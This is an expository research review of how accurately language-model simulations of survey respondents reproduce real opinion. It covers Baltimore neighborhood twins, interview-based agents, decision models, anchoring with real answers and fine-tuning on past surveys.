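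The twins had useful information about Baltimore's neighborhoods. Their ranking of neighborhoods by how many people would seriously consider each one had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual ranking. For the share of people who knew nothing about each neighborhood, the correlation was −0.36, so the predicted order was closer to backwards than to correct. With only 11 neighborhoods, the negative correlation could easily be due to chance, but the 52-point error for Homeland could not.

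Models have trouble simulating ignorance of something like Homeland because they have read about it. A model has to work out which facts a particular person has never come across, and people seldom write about things they haven't heard of. Bafna and colleagues suggest that models also tend to give a substantive answer when they should express uncertainty. They note that simulated people in Pew's experiment likewise knew too much when asked factual questions.

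The twins' opinions varied too little as well, even though each prompt contained 258 of a real person's answers. With answers scaled from 0 to 1, the average variance across the 22 main questions was 0.06 in the simulation and 0.10 among residents. The largest possible variance is 0.25, when half of people choose each end of the scale. The simulation was also poor at predicting which questions would divide people most. Its rank correlation with the real sample was 0.31, compared with 0.92 between two random halves of that sample.

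Fixing one of these problems would not fix the other. For example, a simulation could reproduce the disagreement among people who know Homeland but still fail to show that most residents have nothing to say about it.

#### Why unconsidered questions suffer most

Narrow answers cause little error when nearly everyone in a group agrees. If 95 percent of Democrats disapprove of a Republican president, a model that predicts 100 percent is off by five points.

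When people haven't thought about a question before, the most common answer may be far from a majority. Suppose 40 percent of Democrats would support a proposal they had never heard of, 25 percent would oppose it and 35 percent would say they don't know. A model that gives every simulated Democrat the most common answer will predict 100 percent support. It identifies the most common answer correctly, but its errors on the three options are 60, 25 and 35 points, an average of 40.

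The persona also helps less with novel questions. When people haven't thought about a question, their answers depend on things like the wording, their mood and the last thing they read, none of which is in a profile. Much of the real variation is then between people whose profiles look the same, and simulations lose that variation.

Running the simulation again doesn't reveal the problem either. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used data in which each of 31 models had answered 20 times as the same employee. They measured the variety in the answers by entropy, converted into a number of equally likely options. The typical model's repeated answers were as varied as a choice between about 1.4 options, compared with 3.9 for real employees' answers to the same questions. A researcher who took the model's consistency for confidence would conclude that the employee had a firm view on almost everything.

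### Are party differences too large or too small?

Studies disagree about whether simulations exaggerate or understate the differences between groups. Smith reports that Pew's simulation exaggerated them, while the THESEUS simulation by Morris and colleagues made the parties too alike. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested fourteen "decision models", a new kind of commercial model that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of text, and concluded that these models make respondents differ too much.

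A natural explanation is how the researcher asks for answers. Asking for a single answer can exaggerate small differences, while asking for probabilities can shrink them.

| Simulation | What the model gave for each person | Differences between people or groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pew's digital twins | An answer | Too large |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues, post-trained models | An answer in its own words | About twice the real size |
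| Grief-Albert and colleagues, base models | An answer in its own words | About 70% of the real size |
| THESEUS | Probabilities | Too small |
| Decision models | Probabilities | Larger than the profiles justify |

How the answers were elicited fits the results in three of the five rows. The base models are one exception, because they gave individual answers and still made groups too similar. Their answers may contain more noise. If 30 percent of a model's answers were random and the rest were perfect, every gap between groups would shrink to 70 percent of its real size. So post-training also seems to affect whether individual answers exaggerate differences between groups.

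#### The decision models

The other exception depends partly on what "too far apart" means. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured how much of the variation in a model's predictions depended on who the person was. For the decision models, the share ranged from 2.4 to 30.4 percent. For comparison, they fitted a simple statistical model to the real answers of 163 other employees, using the same eleven profile facts, and its share was 1.2 percent. These facts predict very little about how a person feels about work, and the decision models gave them too much weight.

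But when the researchers rounded each prediction to a single answer, the simulated employees' answers varied too little. On a typical question, the standard deviation of their answers was 24 to 59 percent of that for real employees.

A model can exaggerate the differences between people and still make their answers too similar. Suppose a decision model predicts an expected score of 3.4 out of 5 for one employee and 2.6 for another, when the evidence justifies a gap of only 0.1. The expected scores are eight times as far apart as they should be. But both round to 3, so the two simulated employees give the same answer, while real people with those profiles give answers from 1 to 5. The invented country of Democrats and Republicans also had too much variation between groups and too little within them.

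The benchmark may be too strict, because a statistical model fitted to 163 people has to make cautious predictions and so probably understates what the profiles could reveal. When the researchers switched an employee's position in the profile between managerial and non-managerial, the typical decision model moved its scores by 0.22 standard deviations, while ordinary generative models moved theirs by 0.47. The real difference between managers and other employees was 0.46. Real managers differ from their colleagues in other ways too, so the effect of switching position isn't strictly comparable with the real difference, but there is no sign here that decision models exaggerate it.

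The subject of the questions may also matter. Party is a very strong guide to Americans' political views, while eleven facts about a Lithuanian employee are a very weak guide to how that person feels about work. A model that adjusted its answers moderately for every profile would understate the differences in the first case and exaggerate them in the second. This would reconcile the THESEUS results with those of the decision models, but it is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

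GPT-6 Luna allows a more direct comparison because OpenAI sells it as both a generative model and a decision model. After rounding, removing differences between questions left 36 percent of the variation in its decision answers and 40 percent in its generated answers. Asking for probabilities added no variety once the researchers had turned each set into one answer. However, the two versions received different prompts and may not be exactly the same model.

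A cleaner test would use one model and one set of personas. Researchers could take the probability distributions that THESEUS produced, replace each distribution with its most likely answer, and see whether the parties then look too far apart. If they do, the elicitation method explains most of the conflict with Pew.

### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for the percentages directly, which halved GPT-4o's error on the Pew questions. This works much better with a strong model. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, the small post-trained models had an average total variation distance of 0.19 to 0.29 when they estimated percentages, compared with 0.27 for guessing equal shares and 0.14 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But a direct estimate doesn't simulate individual respondents, so it can't show how one person's answers relate to each other.

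For studies that need individual respondents, Jang and colleagues propose changing the order of the options and the phrasing of the question each time. This cut the error by 21 percent, from 0.46 to about 0.36, but the result was still much less accurate than GPT-4o's direct estimate. Much of the added variety probably comes from the model's sensitivity to wording, so it is not clear that the right personas disagree.

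Researchers can instead draw each answer at random using the stated probabilities. If a model gives an employee a 60 percent chance of "agree", the researcher draws "agree" 60 percent of the time. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried this with all fourteen decision models. On a scale where 1 means that the simulated and real distributions are identical, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.78 with rounded answers and between 0.83 and 0.96 with randomly drawn ones.

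The draws also distorted the correlations between answers. Suppose that half of the employees with a certain profile are happy and agree with both "I enjoy my work" and "I am proud of my job", while the other half disagree with both. The model correctly gives each statement a 50 percent chance of agreement. If the researcher draws the two answers separately, half of the simulated employees will agree with one statement and disagree with the other, which no real employee does. In the Lithuanian data, separate draws made the pattern of correlations less realistic for every decision model, and for seven of them the score fell by more than half.

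Using a base model avoids the damage done by post-training. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, base models answering as individuals had an error of 0.25 to 0.27, compared with 0.37 to 0.46 for the post-trained versions. Despite this large improvement, the base models only matched equal shares on this measure. They did clearly better than equal shares on a second measure, which gives credit for choosing a neighboring option. The companies with the strongest models don't release base versions, so researchers can't check whether a larger base model would do better.

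Researchers can also train a model further on real survey answers. When Bafna and colleagues did this with earlier waves of the Baltimore survey, the rank correlation for variance rose from 0.31 to about 0.44. The model got better at predicting which questions divide people, but it still underestimated how much they disagree.

A gentler change is to let the model answer in its own words, then have software find the point on the rating scale whose description is closest in meaning. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite research in which this produced more realistic ratings than asking for a number. The method helps if the model's words vary more than its numbers, which is less likely for a post-trained model. The post-trained models that exaggerated group differences twofold also answered in their own words, and their replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording as the base models'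 replies were.

Most of these methods spread answers more widely across the options, but they don't help the model identify who has no opinion. Fine-tuning didn't solve that in Baltimore either. The correlation for which neighborhoods people knew nothing about rose from −0.36 to between 0.20 and 0.34, still far below the 0.90 for neighborhoods they would consider. Morris and colleagues told GPT-5.4 roughly how many people would answer "don't know" on obscure subjects. That can work when a pollster already knows how obscure the subject is, but for a question nobody has asked before, the share of people without a view is one of the things the pollster needs to find out.

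## Does knowing one person well make their answers predictable?

An AI system that predicts its overseer's answer has to be right about one person, or a few, and even a perfect match to a group's overall percentages is little evidence that a system can predict individuals. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer yes to a question and 40 answer no, and a simulation also produces 60 yeses and 40 noes. If it assigns those answers at random, it will match about 52 people (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). In the worst case, it assigns "yes" to all 40 people who said no, and only its other 20 yeses are correct.

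If 60 of 100 people answer "yes", guessing "yes" for everyone gets 60 individuals right, even though it puts the topline at 100 percent. A model can therefore reach 60 percent individual accuracy on this question without any information about the individuals. The upper limit is roughly the retest ceiling, which is how often people repeat their own answers when asked again. If 80 percent of them do, a model that scores 70 percent is halfway between always guessing "yes" and the ceiling.

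Researchers often report a normalized accuracy instead, which is the model's score divided by the retest figure. Here it is 70/80, or 88 percent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing "yes" would score 75 percent on the same measure.

### A two-hour interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to simulate individuals, described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The first version, titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used GPT-4o and reported a normalized accuracy of 85 percent. The figures below come from a November 2026 revision, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

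An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed a script that social scientists had written for another project, starting with the person's life story, and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), and did so again two weeks later. To simulate each person, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript, the person's other survey answers, or both, but withheld the answers they wanted to predict. They also dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had more or less asked already, leaving 150.

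| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Normalized accuracy | Distance covered from commonest answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics, including politics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
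| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The demographic simulation was barely better than giving everyone the same answer. Detailed knowledge of the person clearly improved accuracy, and much of that improvement remained when the researchers randomly deleted 80 percent of each transcript. Accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

But the improvement was much smaller for opinions than for facts. Park and colleagues sorted the questions by type. For 200 participants, they also had a model check whether the interview stated or implied each answer.

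| Type of question | Answer stated or implied in interview | Matched from demographics | Matched from interview | Matched from interview and survey | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and behavior | 70% | 65% | 80% | 81% | 85% |
| Self-descriptions | 72% | 45% | 66% | 68% | 76% |
| Political attitudes and vote | 26% | 62% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 24% | 61% | 65% | 69% | 79% |

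Someone who mentions being on disability for 17 years has effectively revealed whether they have a supervisor at work, but their view of the death penalty is harder to infer from a life story. On attitude questions, the interview improved predictions by only four or five points over demographics alone, and the person's answers to other attitude questions helped more than the interview did.

Every test in the study was a standard instrument. The GSS dates from 1972, the personality test is one of the most widely used in psychology, and economists have run the games in the study, such as the prisoner's dilemma, for decades. The participants' answers weren't public, so the model couldn't have memorized them. But it could have learned from published research which GSS answers tend to go together, and that knowledge wouldn't exist for a new question.

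The personality results also look better than they are. The simulation that used both sources had a correlation of 0.86 with participants' personality scores, compared with 0.95 for the retest. But the researchers calculated these correlations across the five traits within each person. Most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model can do well by giving everyone a typical profile, and using demographics alone gave a correlation of 0.73. A harder test is whether the model can predict which people are more neurotic than others. On that test, the interview simulation's correlation was 0.56 and the retest's was 0.86.

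Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, though they collected the data before it existed.

### Five hundred answers and 164 new outcomes

A team led by Olivier Toubia at Columbia University used questionnaires instead of interviews. The 2,058 Americans in *Twin-2K-500* spent an average of 2.4 hours answering questions over four sessions. More than half of the questions came from personality tests, and the rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on biased judgment, and prices. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a later study of digital twins, reports that twins built from this dataset are about 72 percent accurate, or 88 percent when normalized.

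That first test used well-known experiments and did not compare the twins with simpler predictions. Toubia and several of the same colleagues then ran a much harder test. This was the study by Peng and colleagues that found too little variation in twins' scores. The researchers invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing a person was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1, acting as each participant's twin, answered the same questions.

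The accuracy measure gives partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. For each outcome, the correlation in the last column shows whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
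| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Knowing hundreds of a person's answers did not make predictions detectably more accurate than knowing 14 demographic facts. It did improve the correlation between predicted and real answers, but a correlation of 0.197 still accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. Correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't, because predictions can put two people in the right order without being any closer to their real answers. If the real answers are 3 and 5, predicting 4 for both is off by one point each time. Predicting 4 and 6 is also off by one point each time, but it correctly puts the second person higher.

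On average, the twins' answers were also closer to those the model gave without any information about the person (17.5 percent of the scale away) than to the person's own (25.2 percent away). They varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins did worse than average on politics and on questions with a more socially acceptable answer, which they tended to choose.

#### Why the interview study did better

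The difference in models is probably not the main reason. Park and colleagues' original GPT-4o simulations already beat simpler personas on the GSS. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, and none clearly beat GPT-4.1. The best correlation from any setup was 0.232.

A more likely reason is that the earlier answers had little to do with the new outcomes. Peng and colleagues checked this with XGBoost, a standard method for learning from data which facts predict an answer. Unlike the twins, XGBoost was trained on up to 650 other participants' answers to each new question. The correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers still stayed below 0.29, so the earlier answers held little information that could predict the new ones. The twins did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people, which is respectable for a model given no one's answers to the new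 question.

Park and colleagues ran a similar check on the GSS and got a very different result. A fitted model matched 62.1 percent of answers from demographics and 72.6 percent when it also had the person's other survey answers. Those answers helped because someone's views on one moral or political issue are a good guide to their views on others. Knowing a person well seems to help when the knowledge covers topics close to the question, as it did for the residents of Baltimore, whereas a personality test is much less useful for predicting whether someone will share a news article.

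### Profiles that determine too much

European data show a similarly small benefit from a long record. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* sampled 500 members of the Dutch LISS panel and predicted their 2023 answers to the panel's regular questionnaires. With no information about the person, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of the answers. Adding 34 background facts raised this to 50.7 percent, and adding both a summary of the person's earlier survey answers and the most relevant answers themselves raised it to 53.1 percent.

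The same information improved the population estimates much more, reducing a measure of the distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers by 42 percent. But when the researchers grouped people who had answered alike, the simulated groups bore almost no relation to the real ones. The personas did best on questions that most people answer the same way and worst for people with unusual patterns of answers, so this method would work poorly for an overseer with unusual views.

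The Dutch baseline is also lenient. A model that knows nothing about a person has to guess which answer is most common, so it can't be expected to beat someone who has the real survey results. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used stricter baselines. One was a lookup table of the most common answer among real people with the same demographics, and others were statistical models fitted to real answers.

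The study tested four models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten GSS questions and 16 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. On the GSS, the models at best tied with the lookup-table baseline. On the World Values Survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. Neither giving partial credit for near misses nor using larger models removed the gap.

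Chen and colleagues gave the models only demographics, so they didn't test what happens when a model knows someone well. In their results, a person's politics explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the simulated answers.

Richer profiles have the same problem. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on one real participant in the European Social Survey. The profiles included background and personal values, and the test covered 15 attitude questions. They also fitted a statistical model to the real answers to see how much the profiles could explain.

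| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by the profile, as a share of all human variation | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Correlation with the real person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

If a profile explains 19.2 percent of the variation in answers, a perfect estimate of each profile's average answer would correlate with individual answers at √0.192, or about 0.44. The models reached roughly 60 percent of that correlation. The profile left out most of what makes one person differ from another, and the models filled the gap by exaggerating the information it did include.

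These exaggerations are costly. Set the variance of the real answers to 1, so that giving everyone the average answer has a mean squared error of 1. Gemini's answers had a variance of about 0.89 on this scale. Leaving aside any overall shift, its mean squared error is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance:

1 + 0.89 − 2 × 0.28 × √0.89 ≈ 1.36

For GPT-5-mini, the result is about 1.22. These figures are rough because they combine averages over 15 questions, but they imply that both models did worse than a constant guess, even though their predictions correlated positively with the real answers.

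Suchecki and Florès found that the models relied on whichever fact was closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers removed the most influential fact, the next most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Asking again didn't help much, since the variation between runs was only 12 percent of the human variation that the profile left unexplained. So a model with a long profile of someone will usually find something in it that seems relevant to a new question, and may rely on it far too heavily.

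Park and colleagues offer some evidence that enough relevant information can move a model's answers away from its default and toward the individual's, at least on GSS questions. Their demographic simulations agreed with a simulation that had no information about the person 75 percent of the time, and with the actual person 61 percent of the time. Simulations that also had the interview and survey answers agreed with the no-information simulation 64 percent of the time and with the person 73 percent of the time.

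### Why an extra fact can make a prediction worse

In its second report, Verasight started with its most accurate setup for predicting Trump approval and added instructions to reason step by step and records of whether each of 1,500 people had voted in 2024. One version also included the person's real opinion of Trump's tariffs. All three expanded versions estimated Trump approval less accurately than the original, and the version with the most information was the least accurate.

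Most of these comparisons changed several things at once, including the model. Only the tariff question was added with nothing else changed. Adding it made the simulated answers match those of more real people but made the estimate of Trump approval less accurate. Verasight suspects that the model put undecided people on the wrong side. Matching individuals matters more to an overseer than estimating overall approval, so the report is weaker evidence against detailed profiles than its headline suggests.

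Extra information is less risky in an ordinary regression than in a prompted model. A regression estimates the weight of each fact from real answers, so a useless fact gets a weight near zero. With too few people, it can still fit noise, but researchers can detect this by testing it on people who weren't in the data it was fitted to. A prompted model has no such data, so it relies on what it learned in training to weigh each fact, and the prompt may encourage it to use them all. Verasight, for example, told the model to think very hard about how each trait should affect the response.

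Suppose 52 percent of dog owners support a policy, compared with 48 percent of everyone else, and the two groups are equally large. Without information about who owns a dog, a model predicts 50 percent for both groups and is off by two points. If it has that information and predicts 60 percent for owners and 40 percent for everyone else, it is off by eight. The information was true and the model adjusted in the right direction, but by five times as much as it should have. In general, if a fact changes the correct prediction by *b* and the model changes its prediction by *w*, the squared error is *b*² without the fact and (*w* − *b*)² with it. Using the fact increases the error whenever *w* is more than twice *b*.

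Fitting a model to real answers corrects such weights. Park and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers, and it matched 75.2 percent of GSS answers, compared with 72.8 percent for the prompted Claude. But this method requires other people's answers to the same question. Their fitted decision trees needed about 200 such answers to predict as well as Claude did from an interview alone. When nobody has answered a question, there is no data to correct the weights, and a prompted model may be the only option.

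### Questions the person hasn't considered

None of these studies recorded whether participants had thought about a question before. The closest evidence comes from situations that the person's file didn't cover.

The economic games are one example. In the dictator game, a participant decides how much money to share with someone else. Nobody said in the interview how they would play, and the model that checked the transcripts found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5 percent of cases. The table shows the average error across five games with real money, as a share of the possible range.

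| Basis for the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.39 |
| Average choice of all participants | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 0.27 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The person's own choices two weeks later | 0.21 |

With two hours of interview and a long questionnaire to draw on, the simulation predicted people's choices in the games no better than the average did. People's choices in each game had an average correlation of 0.44 with their own choices two weeks later, so they weren't choosing at random, but the simulation's correlation with them was only 0.11. People had fairly stable tendencies that their accounts of themselves didn't reveal. The games are an imperfect stand-in for questions people haven't considered, though, because the models also tended to play more rationally than people do, and everyone has some experience of sharing money.

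Peng and colleagues found a sharper contrast between old and new tests of the default effect, many people's tendency to stick with an option already selected for them. Twins showed the effect strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one. The model had probably read about the classic result, so its success there doesn't show that it could predict the effect in an unfamiliar setting.

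In the GSS data, the interview simulation still did about 5 points better than the demographic one on questions whose answers the interview neither stated nor implied. Park and colleagues also sorted 121 questions by how much people's underlying views tend to change over two years. Less stable opinions weren't disproportionately hard to predict, since normalized accuracy was about the same for the least and most stable thirds. On the least stable third, the simulation with both interview and survey answers matched 68.8 percent of people's answers, and people repeated 74.6 percent of their own. On the most stable third, the figures were 74.7 and 81.7 percent.

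But even the least stable third consisted of familiar subjects on which most people's views hadn't changed between surveys, so this result doesn't cover questions a person has never considered.

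## How much do a few real answers improve the prediction?

Researchers can improve a poor prediction by combining several models, fine-tuning one on past surveys, or interviewing some people. Interviews help most, even when people answer only related questions. Bang and colleagues compared extra models with real answers by measuring how many respondents each was worth.

### Sixteen models with the same mistakes

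Combining all sixteen models in the study predicted answers only slightly better than using the best one alone. On the 961 older survey questions, the best weighted average was worth 24.8 respondents, compared with 23.2 for Claude Fable 5.2 alone. This slightly overstates the gain, because the researchers chose the weights on the same questions they used for scoring. On the 250 new polls, the combination was worth 50 respondents and the best model 49. If the models made unrelated errors, their worths would add up to 207 respondents on the older questions.

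The reason is that the models tend to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction. Suppose two models have the same mean squared error, G, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of their predictions has a mean squared error of

(G + G + 2ρG) / 4 = G(1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two equally good models therefore multiplies worth by 2/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors were uncorrelated (ρ = 0), worth would double. With a correlation of 0.8, adding the second model multiplies worth by only about 1.11, and adding unlimited equally good models with the same correlation would multiply it by 1/0.8, or 1.25.

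GPT and Claude models of similar strength had error correlations of 0.68 to 0.81, although competing companies built them. Adding a second model of any kind typically raised the stronger model's worth by 2.7 percent, while averaging two runs of the same model raised it by 1 to 3 percent. Bang and colleagues suggest that models without web search lack the same information because they learn from largely the same public record.

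This also makes agreement between models weak evidence that they are right. On the older surveys, when the best model missed a share by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time. If their errors were unrelated, this would happen about 50 percent of the time. The average squared distance between the two models' predictions was 0.011, compared with about 0.03 between their predictions and the real shares. A researcher who checks Claude's estimate against GPT's will therefore usually find that they agree, whether or not the estimate is accurate.

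The same thing happened when models predicted which AI responses human raters would prefer. The best model was worth 14.3 raters, and twelve models together were worth 15.8.

### Using one known answer to correct another

Combining models' predictions doesn't cancel out the errors they share, but a few real answers can help correct them. If a model makes similar errors on two questions, the real answer to one shows roughly how wrong the model is about the other.

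Suppose a pollster wants to know what percentage of people have a favorable view of each of two senators from the same party. A model predicts 48 percent for the first and 44 percent for the second. A real poll then puts the first senator at 41 percent, so the model was seven points too high. Subtracting seven points from the second prediction gives 37 percent. If the true figure is 38 percent, this correction reduces the error from six points to one.

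Bang and colleagues call this correction an anchor. The remaining error is the difference between the model's errors on the two questions. If those errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of ρ, the mean squared error becomes

G + G − 2ρG = 2(1 − ρ)G

so the anchor multiplies worth by 1/(2(1 − ρ)). At a correlation of 0.8, that is 1/0.4, or 2.5.

| Correlation between errors | Worth multiplied by a second model | Worth multiplied by one real anchor |
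|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 2.50 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 10.00 |

Below a correlation of 0.5, correcting the prediction with the anchor makes it worse. If the second senator belonged to the other party and actually had 47 percent approval, the original prediction of 44 percent would be three points too low, and the corrected prediction of 37 percent would be ten points too low. Nobody has measured the correlation for a new question, so the researcher has to judge which known answers are similar enough to use.

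A strong model can make some of these judgments itself. Bang and colleagues randomly split the questions in each of their five weekly American polls in half, 246 questions in all. They put the real results for one half in the prompt and had the model predict the other. The table shows Claude Fable 5.2's results and the typical miss each worth implies on a question that splits 60/40.

| Information added | Worth in respondents | Typical miss (points) |
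|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 8.8 |
| Twelve other models | 32.7 | 8.6 |
| Three real answers from the same survey | 38.5 | 7.9 |
| Ten real answers | 45.3 | 7.3 |
| Half the survey, about 29 answers | 50.5 | 6.9 |

Three real answers thus made the prediction worth about seven more respondents, nearly five times the gain from twelve extra models. But even using half the survey's real answers reduced the typical error by only about two points, so a prediction that was off by 20 points would still be far off.

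Putting the answers in the prompt also worked better than correcting the predictions afterward. On one of the random splits, Fable's predictions were worth 54 respondents with the answers in its prompt and 38 with the best arithmetic correction. Without a language model's predictions, a statistical model given the real answers and the wording of the questions was worth only nine respondents.

### When the survey contains no sibling question

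Most of the benefit came on questions where the prompt included the real answer to a very similar question. Pollsters often ask a battery of similar questions, such as whether people have a favorable view of each of several politicians. For 61 of the 246 questions, the prompt included the real answer to another question from the same battery. On those 61, the worth of Fable's predictions rose from 23 to 125 respondents, and the worth of GPT-6 Astra's rose from 17 to 89.

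On the 185 questions without a sibling, four strong models, including Fable, gained 28 to 41 percent in worth. The other nine models gained 2 to 19 percent. Fable's 28 percent gain shrinks the typical error by only about 12 percent.

A question about an unfamiliar subject is likely to be in this second position. A new politician is an exception, because surveys already ask about other politicians, and those answers help a good deal with the prediction. Verasight's zoning question would have had no such set of related questions unless the pollster had written one for it.

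Bang and colleagues later repeated the experiment using the same method on 126 questions from two polls they had set aside. Eleven GPT and Claude models became 1.5 to 2.5 times as informative with half the survey in the prompt. On the 53 questions that had not appeared in the earlier polls, the range was 1.0 to 1.7, so at least one model gained nothing.

The source of the answers mattered more than their date. Fable was worth 30 respondents without any results, 33 with results from a survey the same pollster ran a week earlier, and 54 with results from the other half of the survey it was predicting. Part of the reason is that the same survey is more likely to contain siblings. But the known and predicted answers also came from the same people, interviewed in the same way, so some of the improvement may reflect the quirks of that sample and pollster. Information about those quirks would help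 a model match the poll without bringing it closer to public opinion.

### From the whole population to one group

Anchoring predictions to real answers works especially well for subgroups, because the known and unknown answers are to the same question. Suppose a model predicts that 50 percent of adults and 62 percent of people under 30 support a policy, but in a poll, only 42 percent of adults do. Adding the model's predicted 12-point gap to the poll result gives an estimate of 54 percent for people under 30.

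Bang and colleagues tested this for 20 groups, defined by traits such as age, race, party and 2024 vote. The table shows Fable's results, measured in respondents from the relevant group.

| Basis for the group's predicted shares | Worth in group respondents |
|---|---|
| The real overall result, used unchanged for every group | 15 |
| Fable without the overall result | 27 |
| The real overall result plus Fable's predicted gap | 116 |
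| Fable with the overall result in its prompt | 163 |

Giving models the overall result produced the largest gain in the study, and even the weakest of the eleven GPT and Claude models benefited. That model, GPT-6 Luna, went from predictions worth 6 respondents from a group to predictions worth 36. With the overall result, Fable's predictions were worth 103 respondents for Black Americans and 118 for Hispanic Americans. The weekly poll interviewed about 170 and 200 people from those groups, so Fable's predicted breakdown was roughly 60 percent as informative as a real one.

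Such predictions could make small groups cheaper to study, but only after a pollster has asked the question and measured the overall result well. For broad groups, a model may not be needed at all. Men's and women's views are usually close to the average, so the overall result alone predicted them as accurately as surveying 179 people from the group would. The best model without the overall result was only as accurate as surveying 34.

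The correction also depends on whether the researcher asks the model about the groups and the whole population in the same request. In a separate test on Democrats, Republicans and independents, a single request worked better. Adding Fable's predicted gap between a group and the population to the population's real result was then as accurate as surveying 99 members of the group. With separate requests, it was as accurate as surveying 65, probably because the errors in the group and population predictions matched less closely and so cancelled out less.

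### Fine-tuning on past surveys

A developer can fine-tune a model by continuing its training on real survey answers. The model may then predict better even when the prompt contains no such answers.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP for this purpose. Its training part contains 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the real distribution of answers in each of 22 groups. The model sees a question and a group, such as people in the South, and assigns a probability to each answer. Training then reduces a penalty, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the following quantity over all the answers:

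real share × ln(real share / predicted share)

The penalty is zero when the predicted shares match the real ones, and it grows quickly when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people choose. If the real split is 70/30, the penalty is about 0.02 for a prediction of 60/40 and about 0.78 for a prediction of 99/1. The training therefore works against the model's tendency to give everyone in a group the same answer.

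Suh and colleagues tested four open models on two sets of questions that they had kept out of this training: the roughly 500 contentious Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table gives the results for the largest model, Llama-3-70B. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and small misses add less to it than large ones.

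| Basis for the prediction | Distance on Pew questions | Distance on General Social Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3-70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning cut the distance by about a third on the Pew questions and 40 percent on the others. That closed roughly 40 to 50 percent of the gap between the prompted model and a fresh human sample. Predictions also improved for groups missing from the training data. The smallest model, Llama-2-7B, was trained on 22 groups, none of them age groups, but it improved about as much for age groups as for those 22.

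Some of this improvement probably came from learning how to express a distribution. The researchers read the models' probabilities for the answer letters, a method that can make an untuned model look worse than it is. A quarter of the training data produced 72 to 78 percent of the full gain, which would also fit a model that quickly learns the format. But learning the format can't explain all of the improvement, because fine-tuning also taught Llama-2-7B to distinguish between groups. After fine-tuning, but not before, changing the level of education named in the prompt shifted the model's predictions in the way real opinion shifts, even for levels left out of the training data.

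More data would help slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as many examples to reach a distance of 0.07 on the Pew questions, which is still more than twice the distance for a human sample. They did not test whether fine-tuning would improve a much stronger model that states percentages directly.

#### How new were the test questions?

The fine-tuning data didn't include the test questions, but the General Social Survey has asked many of its questions for decades, and none was chosen for being something people had never thought about. The results show that what a model learns from one American survey helps it predict answers to another. They give little evidence of how well it would predict answers on subjects that have never been polled.

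Results from other studies are mixed. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports that Kolluri and colleagues trained two small open models on 2.9 million answers from more than 400,000 participants in social science experiments. On experiments outside the training data, the models' errors were 26 and 30 percent smaller than GPT-4o's. But fine-tuning on earlier waves of the Baltimore survey did not help Bafna and colleagues predict how the new questions would rank by average answer. The correlation was 0.71 before fine-tuning and 0.69 or 0.64 afterward, depending on which year's data they used.

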